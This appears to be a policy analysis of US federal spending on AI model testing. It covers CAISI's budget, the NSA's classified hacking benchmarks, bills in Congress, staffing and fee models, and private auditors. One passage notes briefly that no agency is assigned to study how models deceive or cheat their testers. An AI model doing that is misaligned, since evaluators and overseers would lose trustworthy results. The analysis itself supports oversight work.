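The United States publishes only the totals and a few unclassified items from its two intelligence budgets, so any funding in them for the NSA's AI tests is secret. For FY2027, the request for the national program, which covers the main spy agencies, was $81.9 billion (ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026)). The request for the military program was another $50.0 billion, according to the *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* from the Department of War, the Defense Department's secondary name.

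Members of Congress with clearances see more, but they have also complained. According to the House intelligence bill, agencies leave a "significant" amount of money out of the budget papers they send to the committees. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reported that only one part of the intelligence community has ever passed a financial audit without reservations. So even the people who approve this money may not know how much of it pays for testing AI.

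Unclassified accounts are too broad to help much. These are the nearest public figures.

| Agency | Nearest public figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | $131.9 billion (FY2027 request) | All national and military intelligence |
| Energy Department | $1.2 billion (FY2027 request) | AI research and supercomputers |
| CISA | About $3 billion (before recent cuts) | The whole agency |
| Defense Department | $1.07 trillion (FY2027 Senate bill) | Almost all military spending |
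| FTC | About $426 million (FY2025) | The whole agency |

Adding the rows would count some money twice, because much of the intelligence budget is inside the defense budget. The defense figure comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, whose recommendation is within about $25 million of the president's request, a difference more than twice CAISI's annual allocation. The Pentagon also requested some of its AI money as mandatory funding (Congressional Research Service (2026)), which Congress provides outside the annual spending bills, so those bills don't show the full amount.

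Agencies also combine spending on using AI with spending on testing it. In May 2026 the White House approved a secret request for $9 billion, mostly for advanced chips and the data centers to run them, and began moving another $800 million from other programs to buy computing capacity sooner. Congress still had to approve the $9 billion. The same chips can run both an analyst's searches and a hacking test, so a buyer can't easily divide their cost between use and testing. Published information doesn't show what share of the $9.8 billion would go to testing. One-thousandth would be $9.8 million, almost as much as CAISI receives in a year, and a tenth would be $980 million.

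Press accounts often combine the two as well. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA had spent "billions" on using AI to develop weapons that need less human control or to test military networks and nuclear codes. Even that testing mostly examines how networks hold up against AI, rather than what a given model can do and how well its safeguards work.

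### The $5 billion for AI in science

A large federal "AI" figure can contain little or no evaluation money, as a July 2026 pledge shows. Kratsios told the House Science Committee that the government would spend $5 billion to promote AI in science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The sum is 500 times CAISI's annual allocation and is part of the Genesis Mission, the administration's program for using AI in research.

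The White House listed research awards, funding opportunities, scientific datasets and research facilities as uses for the money. A biologist might get a grant to design proteins with an AI model, or a laboratory might prepare climate records for training one. Some recipients will check whether their models give accurate scientific answers, and a few may study evaluation methods. But the list doesn't include testing whether the next model from OpenAI or Anthropic can help someone make a weapon.

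The $5 billion may not be new money for science. Kratsios said it would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. It could also overlap with the Energy Department's $1.2 billion, since that department is central to the Genesis Mission. Adding the two figures could overstate federal spending on AI research, and neither belongs in an estimate of spending on testing.

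### Smaller budgets and new duties

The president's FY2027 budget, released in April, fits poorly with Executive Order 14409, in which Trump ordered CISA in June to extend cyber tools and services to states, local authorities and infrastructure owners. The budget would cut CISA by about $707 million, roughly a quarter. It would also remove state and local cybersecurity programs that the White House called duplicative and close the office that deals with infrastructure owners.

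The White House justified the cut partly by saying that CISA had focused on censorship instead of protecting critical systems. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, replied that the agency spent $2 million on countering information operations in 2023. The proposed cut is about 350 times that amount, so ending that work could account for very little of it.

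Other agencies have the same problem. The budget would cut $993 million from NIST, which the order names as a consultant on the benchmark. The Treasury leads a new clearinghouse for AI-related security flaws but, according to the Congressional Research Service, did not specifically request FY2027 money for it. The order relies on existing appropriations, so agencies have to pay for the new work with money Congress gave them for other work.

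The year before, the White House sought a similar cut to CISA of about $490 million, and lawmakers reduced the proposed cut to between $130 million and $300 million, Government Executive reported. By early December 2026, Congress had not decided on the FY2027 cut. The stopgap law delays it but gives CISA no extra money for benchmarking.

### Should security agencies do more of the testing?

Before the June order, White House officials proposed an AI evaluation center within the intelligence community and Commerce officials objected, according to a Washington Post report cited in Defense One's *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). OpenAI and others in the industry wanted a civilian agency to do the evaluations. The order gave the classified cyber work to the NSA and did not change CAISI's own agreements. Trump has since chosen Jay Clayton, the Director of National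 Intelligence, to lead his Super Intelligence Task Force, which brings AI policy closer to the spy agencies.

The main argument for involving the security agencies is that they have expertise CAISI would need years to build. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" not to give the NSA access to the most capable hacking tools. NSA staff know which attacks worry the military, and they can discuss real weaknesses that a civilian tester may not see. Secret tests also stay useful for longer, because developers can't train on them. Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called the classified benchmarks and closer work with industry important steps toward managing security risks more systematically (IAPS). Himes thought the Commerce Department should have a role too, so supporting the NSA doesn't have to mean closing CAISI.

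The most obvious drawback of having the NSA evaluate models is that less would be published. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* argues that secret evaluation by an intelligence agency undermines public trust in the United States and abroad. A bank choosing a model can't use a classified score, and outside researchers can't check it for mistakes. Defenders can reply that developers and congressional committees may still get the results, and that detailed reports would help attackers. The objection is also weaker because CAISI, a civilian office, has published no report on an American model since 2024. But CAISI can publish when officials allow it, as its reports on Chinese models show, whereas the NSA would first have to declassify its findings.

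Security agencies may also look at too few risks, since the NSA's benchmark measures only hacking. The Energy Department's laboratories could cover biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but no security agency has a public assignment to study how models deceive or cheat their testers. Horizon suggests that different agencies could take the lead if AI caused a biological scare like the one Mythos caused in cybersecurity. Waiting for such a scare before assigning the work would be unwise, because good biological tests take months to prepare.

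Mingyan Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists paper that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it. The fairly objective results of hacking tests partly answer this objection, since a model either breaks into a system or doesn't. But choosing the tasks and the passing score still involves judgment, which Liu proposes having federally funded research centers check.

The NSA also wants to use the models it evaluates. It has been experimenting with Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks and look for weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One. An agency that values a model's hacking ability may be slow to ask the developer to remove that ability. The NSA both protects military networks and attacks foreign ones, so it also has reasons to be cautious, but outsiders can't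 see how it balances these two jobs.

Dividing the work by expertise would avoid most of these problems. The NSA could test models' hacking abilities on classified systems, the weapons laboratories could grade answers about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and CAISI could run the broader tests and publish what is safe to release. CAISI already chairs an interagency task force that could coordinate this, and NIST's FY2027 request includes some money for services from other agencies. Each agency would still need its own access to the model and its own approved computers, and CAISI would need enough cleared staff to understand the results.

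## How much money is proposed, and would it be enough?

Proposals in Congress would give CAISI between $10 million and $100 million a year. The House Science Committee has approved a bill that would authorize $20 million, less than the $27 million the president requested for FY2027. That would pay for short tests of every major model, but not for long ones. With $100 million a year CAISI could test thoroughly and place examiners inside five companies, but it probably couldn't hire fast enough to spend that much in its first three years. The three strictest bills before Congress in December 2026 would give the government far more work, and their sponsors have said little about the cost.

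### The proposals

| Proposal | Yearly sum | Years | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Leadership in AI Act | $10 million | FY2027 only | Voluntary evaluations and standards | Introduced in the House |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | $20 million | FY2027 to FY2032 | Voluntary tests of American and foreign models, standards, studies of trends | Approved in committee, 29–0 |
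| Amendment to H.R. 9363 | $100 million | FY2027 to FY2032 | None beyond the bill's | Withdrawn in June |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million | FY2027 to FY2029 | 27 duties, including licensing private auditors | Discussion draft from June |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | – | – | Evaluations by private testers, power to block dangerous models | Proposed in the House |
| MONITOR Act | – | – | Approval before release, based on private tests | Proposed in the Senate |
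| SAFE AI Act | – | – | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards | Discussion draft |

The dashes mark missing figures, because *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the duties in the last three bills but gives no sums. All sums in the table are authorizations, not appropriations.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would mostly give a legal basis to what CAISI already does. It would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation and give the Commerce Department three months to appoint a director. The director would make voluntary agreements with developers and run classified and unclassified tests for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The bill gives the office no regulatory power and would expire five years after enactment. If it became law in early 2027,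 the office would lose its legal basis partway through the last year of authorized funding.

Representative Ted Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) would keep the center in law for six years but authorize money for only one. The draft by Obernolte and Trahan would authorize $300 million over three years, but the center's legal basis would then end, about when a much larger office would be ready to work at full strength.

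Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is also the lead sponsor of H.R. 9363. He introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July with Scott Franklin, Lori Trahan and others. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), that version set uniform national rules to avoid differing state laws. Trahan's revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

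None of this is likely to become law soon. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Bills that don't pass by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then be in charge, which may give the larger sums a better chance, because Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, has said she would have supported $100 million.

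### The committee debate in June

When the House Science Committee took up H.R. 9363, Obernolte said the $20 million in his own bill was "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, arguing that the office would have too many responsibilities for the smaller sum. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. He expected to have a better idea by the time the bill was ready for the floor.

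Roll Call reported that the committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, also favored more than $20 million. But Babin wanted to authorize the office in a way that "does not undermine future progress on the bill", which suggests he thought the bill would lose votes if the sum were larger. The $20 million is therefore a figure the committee could agree on, not an estimate of what the work costs.

Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's limit on specially hired experts. The bill would let the Commerce Department hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual federal rules and pay them as much as the vice president, whose official salary was $289,400 in 2025. This is close to the $300,000 base salary that AI companies commonly advertise. Paying 15 people the maximum instead of NIST's planned salaries would cost about $2 million more a year before benefits, a tenth of the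 authorized sum. But NIST wants to add 34 people at CAISI, so fewer than half could get the higher pay. Obernolte acknowledged that the right number wasn't clear.

Members gave the office more work without changing its funding. The House Science Committee's record of the meeting lists three amendments that added new subjects: standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models reach their answers, and trends in AI systems that do AI research by themselves. The last could be expensive, because tests of research ability are among the longest and most costly. Lofgren withdrew an amendment on appropriations and the repayment of loans. It may have referred to CAISI's $10 million modernization loan. Repaying that loan in a single year would take half of a $20 million budget.

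On the same day, the committee approved six other bills that would give NIST new AI-related work, including a database of AI flaws and better ways to measure data centers' use of energy and water. Even if CAISI did none of this work, NIST would probably pay for it from the same laboratory account that funds CAISI, so it could compete with CAISI for money.

### Who has asked for more

At a House hearing in July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Obernolte that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that he linked this to recruitment, since people who can test models can earn much more at companies. He wanted CAISI to attract talented people for "tours of duty", a few years in government before returning to industry. He did not endorse a figure, so the $27 million in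 the president's budget remains the administration's only specific proposal.

Obernolte said the eventual need would be closer to $100 million a year. He said OpenAI's disclosure that week of the attack on Hugging Face showed how urgent CAISI's mission was.

In April, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other signatories asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and CAISI. The letter from ARI (2026) has unusually varied supporters, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Carnegie Mellon University, the software company Workday and a software trade association. It specifies no amount, so appropriators could satisfy it with almost any increase. None of the five large developers that have agreements with CAISI signed the letter, although OpenAI has separately called for more CAISI funding.

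Senators have focused on what the office should do. In February, Republican Todd Young, Democrat Maria Cantwell and two colleagues introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, which lists 17 functions for the office, all based on voluntary cooperation. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework in October that includes a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

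### What each sum would buy

Testing every major model released in a year would cost about $6.2 million if six people spent a month on each of 15 models, and $63.4 million if ten people spent three months on each of 36. The table below subtracts these estimates from each proposed budget.

| Yearly budget | After short tests of 15 models | After long tests of 36 models |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $3.8 million left | $53.4 million short |
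| $20 million | $13.8 million left | $43.4 million short |
| $27 million (president's request) | $20.8 million left | $36.4 million short |
| $100 million | $93.8 million left | $36.6 million left |

A budget of $20 million would pay for the short tests in H.R. 9363 and leave a reasonable amount for standards and research. It would not also pay for six examiners at each of the five developers, which would cost about $16.5 million. With $27 million, CAISI could afford both, but would have only about $4 million left for everything else. The bill authorizes the same amount every year, so if costs rose by 3% a year, $20 million in FY2032 would buy what $17.3 million buys in FY2027.

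An authorization of $20 million wouldn't legally prevent Congress from appropriating $27 million. House rules let members object to an appropriation above the authorized level, but the House usually waives those rules for spending bills. Still, the lower authorization would give opponents of the president's request an easy argument.

The $100 million in the Great American AI Act would have to cover more than testing. The draft has 27 lettered duties, compared with eight in H.R. 9363 as introduced. Some are small and unrelated to testing, such as listing the jobs that should have priority for AI training. The larger ones include licensing private auditors, setting their conflict-of-interest rules, reviewing their findings, referring possible violations to the Attorney General, and reviewing every report of a serious safety incident that a developer submits. After paying for six examiners at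 each of five companies and long tests of 36 models, the office would have about $20 million, roughly twice CAISI's present allocation, for these other duties.

The draft's $300 million, which Cybersecurity Dive describes as CAISI's budget, would also pay for the new rules on developers and auditors. The draft would also let the office charge fees to auditors and large developers, so $100 million would not necessarily be the limit.

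### Testing with a deadline

In a voluntary system, a shortage of staff mostly means fewer or later tests. If two other models had come out while CAISI was assessing GLM-5.2, it could have postponed testing one of them. An office that has to approve each model by a fixed date can't do that, so it needs enough staff for its busiest weeks.

The average number of models under review is the number of releases per year multiplied by the length of a review in years. With 36 releases and 30-day reviews, that is

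36 × 30/365 ≈ 3 models.

At six people per model, the office needs 18 testers on average, enough to review three models at once. But if developers released models at random times, more than three would be under review about a third of the time. The office would need six teams, or 36 testers, to have enough people 97% of the time. The figures below assume that each review takes all the time the law allows.

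| Type of review | Testers needed on average | Testers needed to meet about 97% of deadlines | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six people for 30 days | 18 | 36 | $6.3 million |
| Ten people for three months | 90 | 150 | $21.0 million |

In quiet weeks, the extra testers could build new benchmarks or read old logs. A longer deadline would also let the office spread the work more evenly. But companies often release models close together to compete with each other, so the busiest weeks could be worse than this simple calculation suggests.

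An approval system also needs lawyers and careful records, because an official who refuses to approve a model must be able to defend the decision in court. It needs staff to answer the developer's objections while the next review is under way.

Congress would have to decide what happens if the office misses a deadline. If the model is then approved automatically, an understaffed office would approve models that nobody has properly examined, and developers would have almost no reason to lobby for more testers. If the developer has to wait, a shortage of testers would hold up the industry, which would give developers a strong reason to lobby for more.

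The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, but Hashim and colleagues note that private organizations would do the testing, as they would under the FRONTIER Act. The government would therefore need fewer testers, though it would still need staff who could judge the quality of the test reports. The SAFE AI Act would require the most federal staff because government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and again before release, so one model could require two reviews.

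Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay its biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly. But the office would need much of that time to hire. If it hired as fast as the British institute, which recruited more than 100 technical staff in about three years, the office could add around 50 people in 18 months. That would be enough for five teams of six and their ten support staff, as long as the money arrived at the start.

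### Duties without money

Congress often creates a duty in one law and leaves the funding to a second, which may never pass. Lieu's bill avoids this problem by making the center "subject to the availability of appropriations", so the government would not have to set it up without funding. H.R. 9363 has no such condition. It would require the Commerce Department to establish the center within 60 days of enactment and the office to publish a definition of the systems it covers within 180 days.

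If Congress passed H.R. 9363 but kept appropriations at their current level, NIST could meet the early deadlines cheaply by renaming CAISI and appointing a director. It would then have to spread about $10 million over more work or take money from other laboratory programs. An agency can't ignore a duty set by law while it has money available for it. In *In re Aiken County* (2013), a federal appeals court ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to resume reviewing a nuclear waste site in Nevada, although the commission had only about $11 million left for a review that would cost far more. The court told it to continue until the money ran out or Congress changed the law.

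FedScoop reported that CAISI received $10 million in each of FY2024, FY2025 and FY2026. Over that period, the AI Action Plan added 17 assignments to its work. Some are still unfinished, which the flat budget only partly explains.

Underfunding has worse consequences when companies have duties too. Under the Great American AI Act draft, developers would have 15 days to report a serious safety incident and would need licensed private auditors to review their work. If the office had no staff to grant licenses, developers couldn't hire the auditors the law required. Incident reports would still arrive, and the government could be embarrassed if it left a warning unread and the same failure later hurt people.

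The draft's fees would help, because the office could spend them without waiting for an appropriation. But it would first have to set the fees through a formal rule with public comment, and it would need staff to write the rule.

### The case for a large increase

The best argument for a large increase is that the possible damage is enormous compared with the cost of testing. The Great American AI Act draft counts a risk as catastrophic if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Raising CAISI's budget from $20 million to $100 million would cost another $80 million a year. To justify that expense, the extra testing would have to cut the annual chance of a $1 billion disaster by eight percentage points, which seems unlikely. For a $100 billion disaster, a cut of 0.08 percentage points would be enough.

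The calculation depends on whether testing prevents harm, and nobody has measured that. CAISI can find a dangerous ability and warn the developer, but it can't stop the release. Its findings would be more useful under the MONITOR or SAFE AI Acts, which would let the government block a model. A funding increase would do more good if Congress also gave someone the power to act on the results.

Britain's institute spends about $88 million a year, and American developers credit it in their safety documents with finding vulnerabilities. Obernolte's figure of $100 million would therefore give CAISI a budget close to that of an office that does this work well. CAISI might not do as well with the same money, but the comparison makes a tenfold increase seem less extravagant.

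### Objections and replies

NIST's budget papers show that it obligated only 75% of its AI money in FY2025. Critics of an increase can cite this figure, and Congress might reasonably ask NIST to use what it has before giving it more. But NIST doesn't report CAISI's obligations separately, so the figure is weak evidence of how much of its money CAISI obligated. Congress could easily find out by asking NIST. H.R. 9363 would require an annual report on the center's budget, although it doesn't specifically require the report to include how much of the money the center obligated.

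Slow hiring is a more serious objection, and Kratsios told Congress how hard it is to recruit testers. Suppose CAISI started with 30 people and added 35 a year, about the British pace. It would average 47.5 staff in the first year, 82.5 in the second and 117.5 in the third. If each cost $350,000 a year and staff were half of total spending, as in the estimate for long tests, CAISI could spend the following amounts.

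| Year | Average staff | Amount CAISI could use |
|---|---|---|
| First | 47.5 | $33 million |
| Second | 82.5 | $58 million |
| Third | 117.5 | $82 million |

The total is about $173 million, so $127 million of the Great American AI Act's $300 million would be left over. Kratsios drew the opposite conclusion from the difficulty of hiring, arguing that CAISI needs resources to recruit. He is right that higher pay would help, but providing the full $100 million in the first year would not speed up clearances or interviews much. A budget that rose each year would better match the pace of hiring. The $27 million request is close to what CAISI could use in the first year, especially if the appropriation doesn't arrive until March 2027.

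Others would rather rely on private testers, who can hire quickly and pay more. Two of the three strictest bills take this approach. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. METR's rapid start at Anthropic supports the case for private testing, but Anthropic redacted much of METR's most informative evidence. Private testers also generally can't use classified benchmarks. If they do most of the testing, the government will need fewer testers of its own but more people to license and check the private ones, so the savings would be smaller than they look.

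A larger office could also favor large companies. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. H.R. 9363 would give AI developers a chance to do this, because the office would have to consult them before publishing any standards. Developers with big policy teams would have the most to say. Requiring approval before release could add to their advantage, since a start-up with only one model would have nothing else to sell while it waited.

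The original FRONTIER Act tried to limit this problem by adjusting its requirements to the size of the developer. Franklin, one of its sponsors, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". The objection is also a weak argument for a smaller budget, because a small office depends more on companies for computing, technical advice and free access to models, and would take longer to approve a start-up's model. Congress could reduce the risk more directly by requiring the office to consult outside researchers and small companies as well as large ones.

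The fear of political control is harder to answer. Under H.R. 9363, the Commerce Department would appoint the director, and nothing in the bill would stop it from dismissing a director whose findings it disliked. An administration could also interpret NIST's stated aim of protecting "free speech and American values" to suit itself. With more money and the power to block models, officials could pressure companies they disliked.

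But keeping CAISI small has not protected it, as the pause in publication showed. Some of the bills contain modest safeguards. H.R. 9363 would let the director publish evaluations and send recommendations directly to the National Security Council, but the office would need developers' consent to release information they had supplied. Lieu's bill, which authorizes the least money, has the strongest protection for staff. It would apply federal rules on scientific integrity and let employees report violations anonymously.

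## Who else could do the testing or pay for it?

Developers could pay for a federal testing office through fees, as nuclear plant owners and drug companies pay their regulators. Fees are the best way to pay for a large office, but only if Congress makes testing compulsory. Private auditors or research centers that work for the government could do some of the testing, and AI companies could lend more computing power and staff. For classified tests, existing research centers are the best outside choice. The government still needs its own experts to set the tests and check the results.

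### How nuclear regulation and drug review charge for their work

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) got its FY2026 budget of $971.5 million in the same January 2026 law that funded NIST. It then recovers most of the money from the companies it regulates, according to its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). By law it must recover about 100% of its budget, apart from certain excluded work. The exclusions, such as homeland security work and fee exemptions for nonprofit colleges, came to $152.6 million, which left companies to pay $818.8 million, or 84% of the budget.

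Service fees, for work such as reviewing one company's application or inspecting its plant, were to raise $188.2 million of this. Annual fees on license holders were to raise the other $630.6 million. The commission bills for most services by the hour:

hourly rate = (staff, support and overhead costs − certain receipts) / (direct staff × hours each spends on direct work).

The commission's hourly rate rose from $318 to $337 in FY2026, mainly because it expected to have about 121 fewer direct staff and so spread its overheads over fewer hours. A full-time reviewer, at 1,481 hours a year, costs companies about $499,000 a year. If CAISI charged the same rate, a one-month test by six people would cost the developer $250,000, and a three-month test by ten people would cost $1.25 million.

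Drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in a similar way. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* lists a FY2027 fee of $4.6 million for an application with clinical data and a yearly program fee of $416,857 for an approved product. The base revenue target is $1.515 billion, almost 6% more than the year before. Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027* (2026) says program fees will raise 80% of the total and application fees 20%.

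The NRC also gets 77% of its fee income from annual charges, which keep its income steady when few applications arrive. Annual charges would suit an AI testing office because nobody can predict how many models companies will release next year.

### Why Congress still has to approve the spending

The Constitution bars agencies from spending money without an appropriation, and federal law generally requires officials to deposit the money they collect in the Treasury. An agency therefore needs permission from Congress both to keep its fees and to spend them. The FDA, for example, can collect and spend drug fees only up to the amount set in appropriations acts. During the shutdown in autumn 2025, it could use fees left over from earlier years, but it could not accept new applications that required a FY2026 fee.

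The authority to charge fees can also expire. Congress has to renew the drug fees every five years, and the current law lasts until September 2027, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page.

Congress can instead give an agency permanent permission to spend the fees it collects. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, for example, charges national banks for their supervision and spends that money without waiting for an annual appropriation. In *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an appropriation need only identify a source of money and its purpose. The discussion draft of *The Great American AI Act* would let CAISI spend its fees in a similar way.

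Fees would help even if Congress had to approve them each year. They offset spending in the appropriations bill, so a $100 million office that recovered 84% of its costs would take only about $16 million from the total that NIST shares with the Justice Department and the science agencies.

Charging AI developers for CAISI's tests would be difficult because the tests are voluntary. NIST already charges laboratories to calibrate their instruments, but those customers want the certificate. An AI developer could avoid the fee by declining the test, so charging would probably reduce the number of tests. A fee would have to come with a legal duty, such as registration.

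The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with the state from January 2027 and to pay a "pro rata share" of the cost of running the law. The act doesn't specify whether the shares depend on revenue, computing power or the number of companies. New York will fund its new oversight office through similar charges, according to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* page on Kris Yotam's wiki.

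### Dividing $100 million among five developers

Suppose Congress created a $100 million office, the largest sum in the current proposals, and charged five American developers for it. Taxpayers could still pay for work that benefits no particular developer, such as general standards and tests of Chinese models. If the office exempted the same share of its budget from fees as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does, taxpayers would pay $15.7 million.

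The developers' shares depend on the formula. The July version of the bill sets thresholds of $1 billion and $10 billion in AI development spending over three years for its two upper tiers, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). In the example below, four developers spent $10 billion each and a fifth spent $1 billion. The last row assumes 24 releases a year, five from each larger developer and four from the smaller one.

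| Formula | Each larger developer | Smaller developer | Taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of all costs | $20.0 million | $20.0 million | $0 |
| Equal shares after exclusions | $16.9 million | $16.9 million | $15.7 million |
| Shares by AI spending after exclusions | $20.6 million | $2.1 million | $15.7 million |
| 80% by AI spending, 20% per release, after exclusions | $20.0 million | $4.5 million | $15.7 million |

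A $20 million charge is 0.6% of what a larger developer spends on AI in an average year but 6% of what the smaller one spends, so equal shares would favor the biggest companies. The mixed formula in the last row is fairer. It includes a charge of about $700,000 per release, which is enough to make developers that release models often pay more, but also gives them a small reason to describe a new model as an update.

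The NRC can spread its costs over dozens of reactors, while this office would depend on five companies. If one of the larger developers stopped building frontier models, the spending formula would raise the bill for each of the other three from $20.6 million to $27.2 million. The office would need a reserve to cover the gap until it could send out new bills.

Companies that pay also expect something in return. Congress introduced drug fees in 1992 after the industry agreed to pay for faster reviews, and the FDA still negotiates its performance goals with drug companies before each renewal. The NRC recently capped some of its service fees because a 2025 executive order called for caps to enforce deadlines. If an AI testing office had such a cap, it would lose the most money on the models that needed the longest tests. Congress could avoid this by using a formula to set fees and letting the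 testers decide how long each test takes.

### Existing research centers as testers

A federally funded research and development center is a private organization, often run by a university or a nonprofit, that works for a government agency under a long-term contract. It can hire staff without following civil service rules and pay them more than an agency can. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists concerns that these centers compete with private firms and take on work outside their original missions.

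In the Federation of American Scientists paper that criticized the NSA's double role, Mingyan Liu proposes that the Defense Department designate existing centers as outside assessors. Liu names MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, the government's approval program for cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a product and federal officials authorize it.

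These centers already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the Defense Department, so they could start within months. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Liu considers the extra cost manageable for the same reasons, but the Defense Department would still have to pay for the added work. The money would not come out of NIST's laboratory budget. The Software Engineering Institute has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million, or $186,000 per person. A team of 30 would cost $5.6 million a year at that average and $10.5 million at the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 per AI scientist.

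A testing organization can be independent of AI companies and still depend on the government. The Center for Communications and Computing works mainly for the NSA, so it would be checking its own sponsor's standards. Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute are better choices for checking those standards, although they too depend on the Defense Department, which wants to use the models.

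### A new National AI Laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists has also proposed a new National AI Laboratory for the Commerce Department. It would study how to measure AI systems, test them for security risks and advise on export controls. A small version with dozens of researchers and support staff would cost "a few tens of millions of dollars per year". The proposal cites the Software Engineering Institute's $130 million as a guide to the cost of the full version. Congress would fund either version through appropriations, so the laboratory would face the same stopgap funding bills and government shutdowns as CAISI.

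The main advantage of a laboratory outside the civil service is hiring. According to the proposal, new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the normal federal pay cap, and senior researchers earn five times the cap or more. Such a laboratory could close part of that gap and offer researchers the freedom to publish.

The laboratory would be slow to start, however. Recent centers have taken about 18 months to set up, and Commerce's cybersecurity center took 17 months from the first notice to the contract in September 2014. If Commerce announced the laboratory in January 2027, it would open around the middle of 2028 and would then have to recruit. A secure data center would add to the cost. A separate Federation of American Scientists memo, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, estimates that an enlarged CAISI with its own high-security computing would cost $67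 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up.

The federation's two ideas for research centers also conflict. Before creating a center, an agency must show that existing sources can't meet its needs. The laboratory proposal argues that the Software Engineering Institute's AI work concentrates on defense and doesn't include broad evaluation of frontier models, while Liu would use the same institute as an assessor. If the institute did that job well, Commerce would find it harder to justify a new laboratory. The two plans are compatible only if existing centers handle classified hacking tests and the new one does broader research.

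### Private auditors and the Illinois law

Illinois has the only American law that requires outside audits of frontier developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). California and New York only ask developers to describe how they use outside assessors, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* points out.

From 1 January 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all the materials reasonably needed for the audit, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency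 and attorney general. A developer that fails to have an audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

These audits are a poor substitute for government testing. The auditor checks whether the company wrote a safety framework, followed it and met the law's other requirements, but doesn't have to test any model. The company also sets the danger thresholds in the framework. If it set them too high, it could follow the framework, pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

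DLA Piper also notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. Officials may have to go to court to get it. The Illinois General Assembly evidently expected that they might sometimes obtain one, because the act exempts unredacted reports in their possession from public records requests.

The White House's voluntary version has even less detail. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the six companies that signed its September accord are due to hire auditors by 31 December but have no deadline for finishing the audits. Their minimum internal standards for safety controls aren't due until 31 January, so the companies will choose the auditors before settling the standards those auditors are to check.

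### When the tested company pays the tester

Auditors who depend on a company for next year's contract have a reason to please it, even if this year's fee is fixed. Esther Duflo and colleagues measured this effect in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

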